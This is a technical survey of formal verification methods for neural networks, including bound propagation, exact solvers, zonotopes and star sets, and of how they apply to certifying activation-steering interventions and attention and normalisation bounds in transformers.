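Wang and colleagues tested a small digit classifier with 100 units per layer on 1,000 images. CROWN alone proved that 16.0% of the images kept their correct label under every allowed change. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved this for 69.9%, using an exact solver to help compute the intermediate limits. A direct search found no counterexample for 84.2% of the images, so about 14% had neither a proof nor a counterexample. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from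 2021 to 2024.

### Exact solvers

Another approach is to search for a counterexample, an activation in $S$ for which the margin is zero or negative. If an exact solver shows that the constraints contradict each other, no such activation exists and the guarantee holds.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex can't express a ReLU, so the solver gives each unit one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily lets them violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violations one at a time. Changing one variable of a pair usually breaks a linear equation, which the solver restores before it moves on to the next pair. The solver splits a pair into an "on" case and an "off" case only after the pair has needed five repairs. An assignment that satisfies all the constraints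 is a counterexample.

In the two-unit example at $r=0.6$, a violation needs ReLU outputs that sum to at most 0.5. Then $y_1+y_2$ is also at most 0.5, but the box requires it to be at least 0.8, so every case ends in a contradiction. At $r=0.8$, the solver would return an actual activation that causes a violation, such as $(0.2,0)$.

Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off. The solver avoided checking nearly all of them because, after it had tried about a tenth of the units both on and off, tighter bounds often determined the state of all the others. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property took about 110 hours in total for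 the 41 networks on which the solver finished. Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but this implementation used floating-point numbers and monitored the rounding error without a guarantee.

Later exact tools search the cases more efficiently. Mixed-integer solvers give each unstable unit an on/off variable. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Marabou 2.0 minimises the total mismatch within the ReLU pairs, and NeuralSAT records each impossible combination of signs and never tries it again. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the original method to convolutional networks.

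Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after an attack that ran 200 optimisation steps from each of 10 starting points. An exhaustive search then found an equally small change that made the network classify it as a two.

### Carrying a set

A third family of methods carries a geometric description of the whole reachable set forward, layer by layer. This is useful for describing the possible outputs, not just for checking whether one margin stays positive. The methods differ in which steps they compute exactly.

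A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1:

$$\{\,c+e_1g_1+\dots+e_kg_k \;:\; -1\le e_j\le 1\,\}.$$

The box in the example is a zonotope with two such vectors. A linear layer multiplies $c$ and every $g_j$ by the weight matrix. This step is exact, and the shared numbers $e_j$ preserve the dependence that intervals lose. An unstable ReLU bends the set, so it is no longer a zonotope. The usual remedy is to enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula. Each unstable unit adds one new vector for the resulting error, so the description grows only linearly with the number of unstable units, but every enclosure adds some slack.

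Star sets use the same sum but constrain the multipliers with any list of linear inequalities, instead of the fixed range from −1 to 1. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes the two ways of passing a star set through a ReLU.

- The exact way cuts the star in two where the unit's input is zero, which just adds an inequality to each half, and sets that coordinate to zero in the negative half. The number of stars can double at every unstable unit. In the example at $r=0.6$ it ends with three stars, one for each possible row of the table of cases.
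- The approximate way keeps a single star and encloses the ReLU in its triangle, at the price of one new variable and three new inequalities per unstable unit. The example starts with two variables and four inequalities and ends with four and ten.

Finding the range of a value from a star requires solving linear programmes, which can become the largest part of the computation. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) estimate that finding every exact range for one image layer of a common size would take about 10 hours, at a hundredth of a second per programme. They first use quick estimates to rule out most of the candidates. Even so, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact star analysis was almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, an early exact solver, on the collision-avoidance networks,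 and that approximate star analysis was about 118 times faster.

Zonotopes and single stars are always convex, but a reachable set can curve inwards. Polynomial zonotopes can represent such sets by multiplying the vectors by products and powers of the $e_j$, such as $e_1^3e_2$. Kochdumper and colleagues replace each unstable ReLU by a quadratic curve, whose effect on a polynomial zonotope they can compute exactly, and then add an interval for the remaining error. For a unit whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the curve $(y+1)^2/4$ stays within 0.25 of the ReLU and never falls below it, so the enclosing strip is 0.25 high, compared with 0.5 for the strip between parallel lines. The quadratic does worse when one end of the range is much further from zero than the other, as in the example at $r=0.6$, so they suggest trying several approximations and keeping the best. Squaring a sum of 100 terms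 can also produce 5,050 terms, so after each layer the method usually has to replace the set by a simpler one that encloses it.

The table below compares methods on the two-unit example. Except in the last row, each radius is what the method proves without further splitting.

| Method | Limits on the margin at $r=0.6$ | Proves the guarantee for every $r$ below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 3.9 | 0.375 |
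| Zonotope | 0.23 to 2.8 | 0.707 |
| CROWN with the best slopes, or one approximate star | 0.3 to 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Branch and bound, or exact stars | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.75 |

The fast linear method certifies the full true radius here only because the example is small. In deeper networks, the slack from one layer widens the ranges in the next, which makes more units unstable and enlarges their triangles.

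### Applying a verifier to an intervention

All of these methods work on a network cut at an intermediate layer. To certify an intervention at layer 20 of a model, one runs the prompt through the first 20 layers, records the activations, and gives the verifier the remaining layers with $S$ as the input set. The verifier must then prove that a preferred token's margin over the forbidden token stays positive. To forbid several tokens, one repeats the proof for each.

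Some interventions need extra layers in front of the network being verified. If the intervention adds the same vector at every position, the verifier should receive one vector and a linear layer that copies it to each position. If the verifier instead allowed an independent change at each position, a proof would still be sound, but the verifier might fail to prove a bound that holds. For interventions that replace activations, Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the model. One copy processes a variable input, and its activations replace the original ones in the other copy. A standard verifier can then treat the pair as a single network with a region of ordinary inputs.

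An intervention that acts at several layers needs a cut at the earliest of them, with each later change as an additional input.

The choice of layer strongly affects how hard the proof is. A cut near the output leaves fewer non-linear steps, so less slack builds up, and a cut just before the output matrix leaves none. But the guarantee then covers only changes made at that point. Suppose that in the example an earlier layer produces $h$ by doubling its input $x=(0.5,0)$. The later proof covers every change to $h$ below 0.75. A change of 0.4 that moves $x$ to $(0.1,0)$ changes $h$ by 0.8, to $(0.2,0)$, and makes the margin −0.1. The safe radius for $x$ is half that for $h$. In a transformer, an early change at one token position can also alter the activations at later positions through attention, while the proof at the later layer may have held those constant.

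A proof that starts at a later layer can still apply to an earlier intervention if we first show that every activation the intervention can produce at that later layer lies inside $S$. This requires bounding the layers in between, which starting at the later layer had avoided.

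## Is the proof easier when the intervention follows one direction?

A deployed steering vector has only one free number, its coefficient $\alpha$, even if the model adds the vector at every token position, whereas a ball of activation changes in a large model has thousands of dimensions. Once the prompt, the layer and the vector $v$ are fixed, the margin of the preferred token over the forbidden one is a function $m(\alpha)$ of the coefficient alone. The guarantee holds if $m(\alpha)$ is positive for every coefficient in the stated range.

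### Covering a range with tests

Suppose we have proved that the margin changes by at most $K$ for each unit of the coefficient:

$$|m(\alpha)-m(\beta)|\le K\,|\alpha-\beta|.$$

Then $K$ is a Lipschitz constant for the margin along the direction. If running the model at one coefficient gives a positive margin $m$, every coefficient less than $m/K$ away also has a positive margin, so a finite number of runs can certify infinitely many coefficients.

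For example, let $K=20$, let the coefficient range from 0 to 8, and suppose every test gives a margin above 0.5. Each test covers at least 0.025 on either side, or 0.05 in total, so 160 evenly spaced tests are enough. The same grid in ten dimensions needs $160^{10}$ tests, or about $10^{22}$, and this is enough only if $K$ bounds the effect of moving all ten coordinates at once.

An even grid wastes tests where the margin is large. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, instead place each new test where the margin could be lowest. Between neighbouring tests at $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, the margin cannot fall below

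$$\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}-\frac{K(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)}{2}.$$

With $K=20$ and margins of 6 at $\alpha=0$ and 4 at $\alpha=0.4$, this limit is 1, so two tests certify an interval on which the even grid would use eight. The number of tests depends on the number of inputs that vary, not the number of neurons in the network. Ruan and colleagues applied a nested version of the search to eight pixels at a time in digit classifiers with up to 19 layers.

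### Why K has to be proved

Their tool sets $K$ by multiplying the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring tests by a factor greater than 1, rather than deriving $K$ from the weights in advance. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same rule. The search converges to the right answer as the number of tests grows without limit, but whenever it stops, $K$ may still be too small.

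Suppose the margin is 2 everywhere except in a V-shaped dip 0.01 wide, where it falls to −1. If every test misses the dip, every measured slope is zero, so the estimated $K$ is zero and the whole range appears to be certified. The true $K$ is 600. A result that relies on a sampled $K$ is therefore an estimate, even if the rest of the argument is rigorous.

Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a valid $K$, but this $K$ is usually very large for a deep network, and the number of tests grows in proportion to it. If $K$ were 20 million, the example would need 160 million tests.

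A verifier can also work without $K$. It treats $\alpha$ as the network's only input, adds a layer that computes $h+\alpha v$, and runs bound propagation on short pieces of $\alpha$'s range. If the proof fails on a piece, the verifier cuts that piece in half and retries, which tightens the bounds on values inside the network. Making the pieces a hundred times shorter requires a hundred times as many in one dimension, but $10^{20}$ times as many in ten dimensions.

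### Exact answers for ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, we can analyse the whole line exactly. The input to each first-layer unit is a linear function of $\alpha$, so it changes sign at most once, and division gives the value of $\alpha$ where it does. Between these points the first layer is linear, so each piece of the line enters the next layer as a straight segment, and we can repeat the calculation there. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, use this procedure to divide a line into pieces on which the network is linear. The lowest margin on each piece is at one of its ends, so checking the ends of every piece either proves the guarantee or finds a counterexample.

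The two-unit network from the previous section has $h=(1,0)$ and a margin of $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)-0.5$. Steering along $v=(-1,1)$ gives

$$m(\alpha)=0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2\alpha).$$

The only break is at $\alpha=0.5$. The margins at 0, 0.5 and 8 are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so three runs are enough to certify the whole range from 0 to 8. The guarantee for a box around $h$ fails at a radius of 0.75, yet the activation moves as far as $(-7,8)$ along this line without a violation. But the proof covers only this line. If the direction is $(-1,0.8)$ instead, the margin is negative for every coefficient above 2.5.

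The number of pieces determines how much computation the proof takes. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that this number grows at most like $d^l$ in a network with $l$ layers of $d$ ReLUs each. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with $L$ layers that produces $4^L$ pieces from a single input, so exponential growth with depth is possible, but it seems to be unusual. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in randomly initialised networks the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a region of "weak left" that their evenly spaced samples had missed.

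The method fails for transformers because their layers turn straight lines into curves, which no finite set of linear pieces can describe exactly. Normalisation divides by a length that depends on $\alpha$, which turns a line into an arc. Attention then applies exponentials, and most current models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

There is one useful exception, when the intervention comes after the last block and just before the final normalisation. Let $u$ be the residual stream there, and let $c=\gamma\odot(w_i-w_t)$ be the scaled weight difference between the preferred token $i$ and the forbidden token $t$. With no output bias, RMS normalisation doesn't affect which token is ahead, so token $i$ beats $t$ exactly when

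$$c\cdot u+\alpha\,(c\cdot v)>0.$$

The two tokens tie at $\alpha=-(c\cdot u)/(c\cdot v)$ if $c\cdot v\neq 0$. Repeating this for every competing token gives the exact interval of coefficients on which $i$ remains the top token.

### What happens at very large coefficients

In the usual transformer design, each layer normalises the copy of the residual stream it reads, not the stream itself. For this design, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves in four steps what the output tends to as the coefficient grows.

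1. Just after the intervention, the stream at a steered position is $h+\alpha v$.
2. Every later layer reads a normalised copy, whose length stays below a fixed limit however large $\alpha$ is. The layer's output is therefore bounded too.
3. At the end of the model the stream is $h+\alpha v+R(\alpha)$, where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of the later layers' outputs and stays within a fixed bound.
4. The final normalisation divides by a length that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the contributions of $h$ and $R(\alpha)$ shrink to zero.

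With RMS normalisation, the final activation therefore tends to

$$\sqrt d\;\gamma\odot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

as $\alpha$ grows, and to minus this vector as $\alpha$ becomes very negative. Multiplying by the output matrix gives the limiting logits. The prompt no longer has any influence on them.

The result requires $v$ to be non-zero at the steered position. If the model uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average coordinate, the coordinates of $v$ must not all be equal. The proof also depends on where the model normalises. In the original transformer design, which normalises after each addition, every layer shrinks the steering term back to ordinary size, so the outputs of later layers don't become negligible beside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every position, but the argument works separately at each steered position. It doesn't apply at unsteered positions, where the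 stream contains no $\alpha v$ term. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas one common 16-bit format overflows just above 65,000.

A numerical bound on the other terms would certify particular coefficients, which a limit alone doesn't. Suppose $v$ has length 1, the length of $h+R(\alpha)$ never exceeds $B$, and the cosine of the angle between $c$ and $v$ is a positive number $s$. Then token $i$ scores higher than token $t$ for every $\alpha$ above $B/s$. If $B$ is 500 and $s$ is 0.1, a verifier only has to check coefficients up to 5,000. The same $B$ can cover every prompt, because $h$ is the sum of a token vector and bounded layer outputs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a bound on $R(\alpha)$ exists but don't calculate it.

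This part of the range has little practical value, since a model that ignores its prompt is useless. But the limit can quickly rule out some guarantees. If the forbidden token has the highest limiting logit, a sufficiently large coefficient will produce it, so no guarantee against that token can cover an unlimited range.

Checking small and large coefficients doesn't settle what happens in between. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which the logits are linear in $\alpha$. If token $z$ starts with probability $p(z)$, its steered probability is proportional to $p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$, where $M(z)$ measures how strongly the token is associated with the target concept. Most tokens become more likely up to some coefficient and then less likely. Three tokens are enough to show this:

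| Coefficient | Token A ($M=0$) | Token B ($M=1$) | Token C ($M=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 4.55 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 25% | 75% |

Token B is the top token at coefficients from about 2.2 to 6.9, but not at either end of the full range. The theorem concerns the simplified model, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in eleven trained language models. They also found that the models' prediction error levelled off at large coefficients, which fits the proved limit.

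### Bounding the shift in the output distribution

We can also bound how far steering moves the whole next-token distribution, rather than following one margin. The usual measure is the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same. By Pinsker's inequality, no token's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.001 therefore allows a change of at most about 2.2 percentage points, so a top token with a lead of more than 4.5 points remains the top token.

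Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steer reasoning models towards shorter working. For a vector of length 1 added at an intermediate layer, they derive a bound that simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\tfrac14\left(a\alpha+\tfrac12L\alpha^2\right)^2 \quad\text{for } \alpha\ge 0.$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which the logits change with $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 0$, and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the model's sensitivity to its activations changes along the path. The inequality is proved if $a$ is exact for the prompt and $L$ is valid over the whole path.

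In the experiments, however, both numbers are estimates from 50 hidden states. $a$ is the median of the measured rates, so about half of those states have a higher rate. $L$ is the 95th percentile of curvatures, each measured at a single point instead of along the path. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the coefficient calculated this way was close to the point where accuracy began to fall. The rule is therefore promising for choosing a coefficient, but it doesn't certify that the KL divergence stays within the target.

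A bound without estimated constants is possible if the intervention adds a vector $u$ just before the output matrix $W$. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, prove that, for any fixed preceding text,

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\tfrac12\lVert Wu\rVert^2.$$

This holds for $u$ of any size, and everything on the right-hand side is known. But the bound can be very loose because it adds up the changes to every logit in the vocabulary. If $u$ raised all of 100,000 logits by 0.01, no probability would change, yet the bound would be 5. The same proof gives a tighter bound, because in it the KL divergence is expressed in terms of the variance of the logit changes. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the KL divergence is at most one eighth of the squared difference between the largest and smallest logit changes, which is zero in this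 example.

Entesari and colleagues' steering algorithm penalises a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence instead of enforcing either bound. When $u$ is large, this approximation can be higher or lower than the true value. They estimate its matrix from 16 or 32 sampled responses per prompt. They prove explicit limits on the difference between the penalty's gradient and that of the KL divergence for the whole response, but these limits grow with the intervention's size and the response's length. In a test on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the total KL divergence over a response averaged 47.5 with the penalty and 162.2 without it. These averages were measured on text sampled from the unsteered model and are not upper bounds.

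### Sharp directions and local approximations

The constant $L$ is hard to determine because a model's sensitivity varies greatly with direction. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measure this variation with the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to the steering vector. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The loss is the negative log-probability of a chosen target token at the start of the response, such as "I" for a refusal that begins "I can't".

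They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, for 36 conditions. In each condition, they averaged over 12 prompts and used an iterative method to estimate the most and least curved directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest estimated curvature ranged from 50 to 3,727. These ratios depend partly on the number of iterations. In one check, the ratio rose from 766 after 20 iterations to 1,488 after 80.

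The 15 sharpest directions accounted for only about 1–5% of an ordinary steering vector's squared length. When the researchers steered along that component alone, rescaled to the vector's full length, the model favoured the undesired token on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. They interpret this as evidence that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour. But random directions gave rates of 60–86% in most conditions, and the measure doesn't subtract the unsteered model's preference, so the rates alone are weak evidence of a reversal.

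The generation experiments are more persuasive. Removing the sharp component improved on the ordinary vector in all 25 conditions. On Qwen, the ordinary vector was meant to strengthen refusal but reduced it from 78% to as little as 36%, whereas the vector without the sharp component raised it to 88–98%. On Llama, the sharp component made up 2.6% of the vector's squared length, and removing it cut the KL divergence from the unsteered model by a factor of three to four.

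A small component can have this much influence because the curvature in each direction is weighted by that direction's share of the vector's squared length. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and 2% of a vector's squared length lies in the first direction. The curvature along the vector is then about 21, and the component in the first direction contributes 20 of it.

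Curvature limits how far a local approximation can be trusted. At a distance $r$ from a tested point, a straight-line approximation is off by roughly $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. For the same error, the approximation reaches about 61 times as far in the flattest direction as in the sharpest when the ratio of their curvatures is 3,727, and about 7 times as far when it is 50. These figures assume that the curvature stays the same away from the tested point. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the curvature at a coefficient of 1, and their formula for the effect of removing the sharp component does not explicitly bound the higher-order terms. They support their results at larger coefficients only with experiments.

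A certificate would need a proved upper limit $C$ on the margin's curvature over the whole range of coefficients. A test with margin $m$ and slope $g$ would then guarantee a margin of at least $m-|g|r-\tfrac12Cr^2$ at distance $r$ from the tested coefficient. With a margin of 0.5 and a slope of 1, each test would guarantee a positive margin up to a distance of about 0.41 on either side if $C$ were 1, but only about 0.18 if $C$ were 21.

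## How do verifiers handle attention and normalisation?

Bound propagation works well on ReLU networks because each non-linear step takes a single number and has a graph that two lines can enclose. Transformers have three steps that are harder to enclose. Attention multiplies two uncertain numbers, softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all positions, and normalisation divides by a scale that changes with the activations.

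An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position, each by multiplying the activation there by a weight matrix. A position with query $q$ then reads from the positions $j$ as follows:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The attention weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. An intervention can change both the weights and the values, so the verifier has to allow for both.

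### Multiplying a query by a key

Take one coordinate of a query and one of a key, and suppose that an intervention moves them in opposite directions:

$$q=2+\delta,\qquad k=2-\delta,\qquad -1\le\delta\le1.$$

$q$ and $k$ each range from 1 to 3. Their product is $4-\delta^2$, which stays between 3 and 4, but a verifier that treats them as independent computes a range of 1 to 9. A product of 1 would require both to be at their lowest together, but $q$ is lowest when $k$ is highest. The computed interval is eight times as wide as the true one, and a real attention score adds up dozens of such products.

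Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, published the first verifier for transformers. It encloses each product between two planes. If $q$ lies in $[l_q,u_q]$ and $k$ in $[l_k,u_k]$, then

$$l_k q+l_q k-l_q l_k\;\le\; qk\;\le\; u_k q+l_q k-l_q u_k.$$

Multiplying out $(q-l_q)(k-l_k)\ge0$ gives the lower plane, and multiplying out $(q-l_q)(u_k-k)\ge0$ gives the upper one. In the example, the lower plane is $q+k-1$, which always equals 3 because the $\delta$ terms cancel. The upper plane is $3q+k-3=5+2\delta$, which is at most 7, so the limits are 3 and 7 instead of 1 and 9.

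The verifier breaks softmax into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. It bounds the exponential and the reciprocal above and below with lines, and the product with planes. The lower line for the exponential must stay above zero, because otherwise the bound on the denominator could reach zero and the reciprocal would have no upper bound.

Attention also makes CROWN's backward pass slow, because every output position depends on every input position. Shi and colleagues therefore propagated the linear bounds forwards through attention and backwards through the rest of the network. On a small model, this cut the time from 140 seconds to 26 with almost no loss in the certified radius.

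The models had one to three layers and were trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The perturbation set was a ball around one word's embedding, the vector that represents the word before the first layer. The table gives average results, measured in Euclidean length, for ten Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses.

| Layers | Radius certified with intervals | Radius certified with linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the label |
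|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The linear bounds were much better than intervals, but their certified radius still shrank by more than half when models went from one layer to three. The distance to the nearest harmful word barely changed, so there is no sign that the deeper models were that much more fragile. On movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the certified radius fell more slowly, from 0.454 to 0.173. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly at the time.

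### Better sets and more cases

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced multi-norm zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope limits each of its multipliers separately, so it can't represent a ball exactly. If it encloses the ball in a box, the box's corners in 256 dimensions are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A multi-norm zonotope represents the ball exactly by adding a group of multipliers with a limit on their combined length. Later work applied a related set, the constrained polynomial zonotope, to BERT-tiny and GPT-2.

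Branch and bound can also tighten the bounds. Splitting an exponential's input range helps because each piece is closer to a straight line, although no piece becomes exactly linear, as it does when a ReLU is split at zero. Between 0 and 2, the line joining the ends of the exponential curve is up to 1.52 above the curve. Splitting at 1 reduces the largest error to 0.58, and splitting at 1.24 reduces it to 0.37.

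The choice of splitting point therefore matters. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which works out good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. During verification, it uses the linear bounds to estimate quickly which split would help most. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN and also handles computations beyond ordinary networks, such as planning power flow in an electricity grid.

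### Weights that must add up to 1

A verifier that bounds each attention weight separately ignores the fact that they add up to 1. Suppose it has established these ranges:

$$0.5\le a_1\le0.7,\qquad 0.3\le a_2\le0.5,\qquad 0.2\le a_3\le0.4.$$

The weights sum to 1, and the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3. This puts it at least 0.2 below the first, whereas the limits taken separately would allow the two to tie at 0.5. In this case the lower limits add up to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two lower limits were 0.45 and 0.25, many combinations would be possible, but the second weight would still be at least 0.1 below the first.

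The sum isn't the only constraint, because softmax may be unable to produce a given set of weights from the allowed scores. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the exact lowest average when each score has its own interval and the values are fixed numbers:

1. Sort the positions from the lowest value to the highest.
2. Set the scores of the first $m$ positions to their upper limits and all the other scores to their lower limits.
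3. Compute the average for every $m$ from zero to the number of positions, and take the smallest.

This works because raising one score, with the others fixed, moves the average in only one direction. The lowest average therefore occurs when each score is at the top or bottom of its interval. Sorting then reduces the number of combinations to check from $2^K$ to $K+1$ for $K$ positions.

For example, let three positions have values 0, 1 and 4, and let each $e^{s_j}$ range from 1 to 2. The four candidates are 1.67, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.67, so the average is never below 1.2. Bounding each weight separately, between 0.2 and 0.5, would only guarantee an average of at least 1.0. Also requiring the weights to sum to 1 would raise this bound to 1.1, at weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No allowed scores produce those weights, because when the first weight is 0.5, the other two must both be 0.25.

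Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this calculation into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to a set limit. For models that told handwritten zeros from ones, with a limit of 0.03, the verifier certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits and a limit of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. On Fashion-MNIST clothing images, in a model that also had a feed-forward layer, a hybrid of the two methods raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0% at a limit of 0.02.

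The new verifier certified 62.5% of 24 small synthetic problems, taking about 0.03 seconds each. α-CROWN certified 50% in 1.5 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN's branch and bound also certified 50%, taking over four minutes each on average. α-CROWN did better in another test, on a block with several attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation with different weights), where it certified 41.0% compared with the new verifier's 33.7%.

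This is the tightest bound that can be computed from only the score intervals and the fixed values. Tightening it further requires information that the intervals leave out. For instance, if the same change raises a position's score and lowers its value, its highest score and highest value never occur together.

### Tighter bounds on the product

The two planes that enclose a product also have mirror images. For the upper limit, the second plane is

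$$qk\le l_k q+u_q k-u_q l_k.$$

In the query and key example, the first upper plane is $5+2\delta$ and the second is $5-2\delta$. Each reaches 7 on its own, but the product must stay below both, so it never exceeds 5. However, the smaller of two planes has a crease where they cross, and a verifier that kept every crease would have to check an exponentially growing number of cases.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, solve this with a rewriting. The smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$ equals $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, so the existing ways of bounding a ReLU apply. Replacing the ReLU by a line of slope $s$ gives

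$$qk\le(1-s)\times(\text{first plane})+s\times(\text{second plane}),$$

which is valid for any $s$ from 0 to 1. At $s=0$ this is the 2020 bound. At $s=0.5$ the $\delta$ terms in the example cancel, and the upper limit becomes 5.

Their tool, BuFFeT, has two versions. The simpler one uses a fixed rule to pick one of the two planes for each product, which would not help in the example. The other adjusts all the slopes together by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 tests on sentiment classifiers with up to six layers for the Yelp and SST reviews, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. The perturbation was again a change to one word's embedding, but they measured its size as the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates (the $L_1$ norm).

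For one-layer models, BuFFeT certified about the same radius as the 2020 verifier. In the best cases, the version with adjustable slopes certified 3.6 times the 2020 verifier's radius at six layers and about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. That version took about 16 minutes on average for the six-layer SST model, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 verifier.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of query and key, rather than softmax, makes the worst case hard to compute. If a query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values. When the scores can move by about 1 or 2, no efficient method can always estimate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP. If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token, and an efficient exact method exists for common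 perturbation sets such as boxes and balls.

When the query varies, Ataei bounds a whole attention head at once. The method introduces a separate variable for each product of two unknowns and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. In the small example, the method treats $\delta^2$ as a quantity between 0 and 1, which gives the exact limits for $4-\delta^2$.

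| Method | Limits on the product in the example |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 to 9 |
| One plane above and one below | 3 to 7 |
| Best mixture of planes | 3 to 5 |
| A separate variable for $\delta^2$ | 3 to 4 |

Softmax still adds some error, but Ataei proves that the total error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's radius. Halving the radius divides the error by about four, while the head's output moves about half as far, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of the movement. With interval bounds, the error only halves, so that fraction stays the same.

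Ataei tested this on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using five short prompts. The perturbations ranged over Euclidean balls around the normalised activations that each head reads, at every position up to the one being checked. With a radius of 0.1% of each activation's length, the median error was at most 0.9% of the range over which the head's output could move. With a radius of 1%, the median error was 13.5% of that range. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

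The perturbation is inside a trained language model, but the certificate covers only one head's contribution in one chosen direction, not the model's next token. Computation time also grows quickly with text length, from a median of 22 seconds per head for 5 tokens to more than six minutes for 13.

### Dividing by an uncertain scale

Normalisation has the same problem as the query and key product, because the numerator and the scale depend on the same activation. Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, where the first lies between 1 and 3 and the second is 0. RMS normalisation divides the first coordinate by a scale that grows in proportion to it, so the result is always 1.41 (before the learned scaling). Bounding the coordinate and the scale separately gives a range of 0.47 to 4.24 for that result.

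The error can become far worse in high dimensions. For example, an activation with 100 coordinates, each equal to 0.5 or −0.5, has length 5 and root mean square 0.5. A change of length at most 1 can't reduce the root mean square below 0.4, but it can push any single coordinate past zero. A verifier that bounds each square separately must therefore allow all the squares to be zero at once, which makes its lower bound on the root mean square zero. Only the small constant $\varepsilon$ then prevents division by zero, so the upper bound on the output becomes very large.

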